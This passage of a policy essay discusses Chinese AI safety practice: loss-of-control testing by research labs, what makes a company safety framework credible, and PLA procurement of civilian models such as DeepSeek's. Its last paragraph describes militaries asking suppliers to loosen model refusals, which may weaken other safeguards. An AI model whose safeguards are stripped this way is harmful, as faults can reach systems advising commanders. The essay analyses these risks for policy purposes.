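It is harder to tell how much the companies themselves do. The best-known Chinese tests for loss of control come from organisations such as Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, none of which is a leading commercial developer. Companies may run similar tests in private, but the Asia Society's delegation noticed a focus on compliance, which is closer to what the sceptics would predict.

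A published safety framework would be good evidence of restraint if it specified a test result at which the company would stop, and better evidence if the company later stopped. A general promise to develop AI responsibly would not show whether the company was restrained, and neither would a framework that let the company raise its threshold whenever a rival released a stronger model.

Civilian safety practice also matters to the PLA, because the PLA increasingly buys from civilian companies. McFaul and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership. Two-thirds of those companies had started after 2010. Some of the requests that Probasco and colleagues read specified DeepSeek's models by name. A fault that a developer missed in a chatbot could therefore end up in software that advises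 a commander.

If regulators made developers fix the fault, the PLA would also get a safer model without adopting any rule of its own. That would happen only if the military version kept the civilian safeguards, and an army has reasons to ask developers to remove them. For example, a navy has little use for a model that refuses to discuss how to attack a ship, but a supplier that loosens that refusal may accidentally weaken other safeguards.
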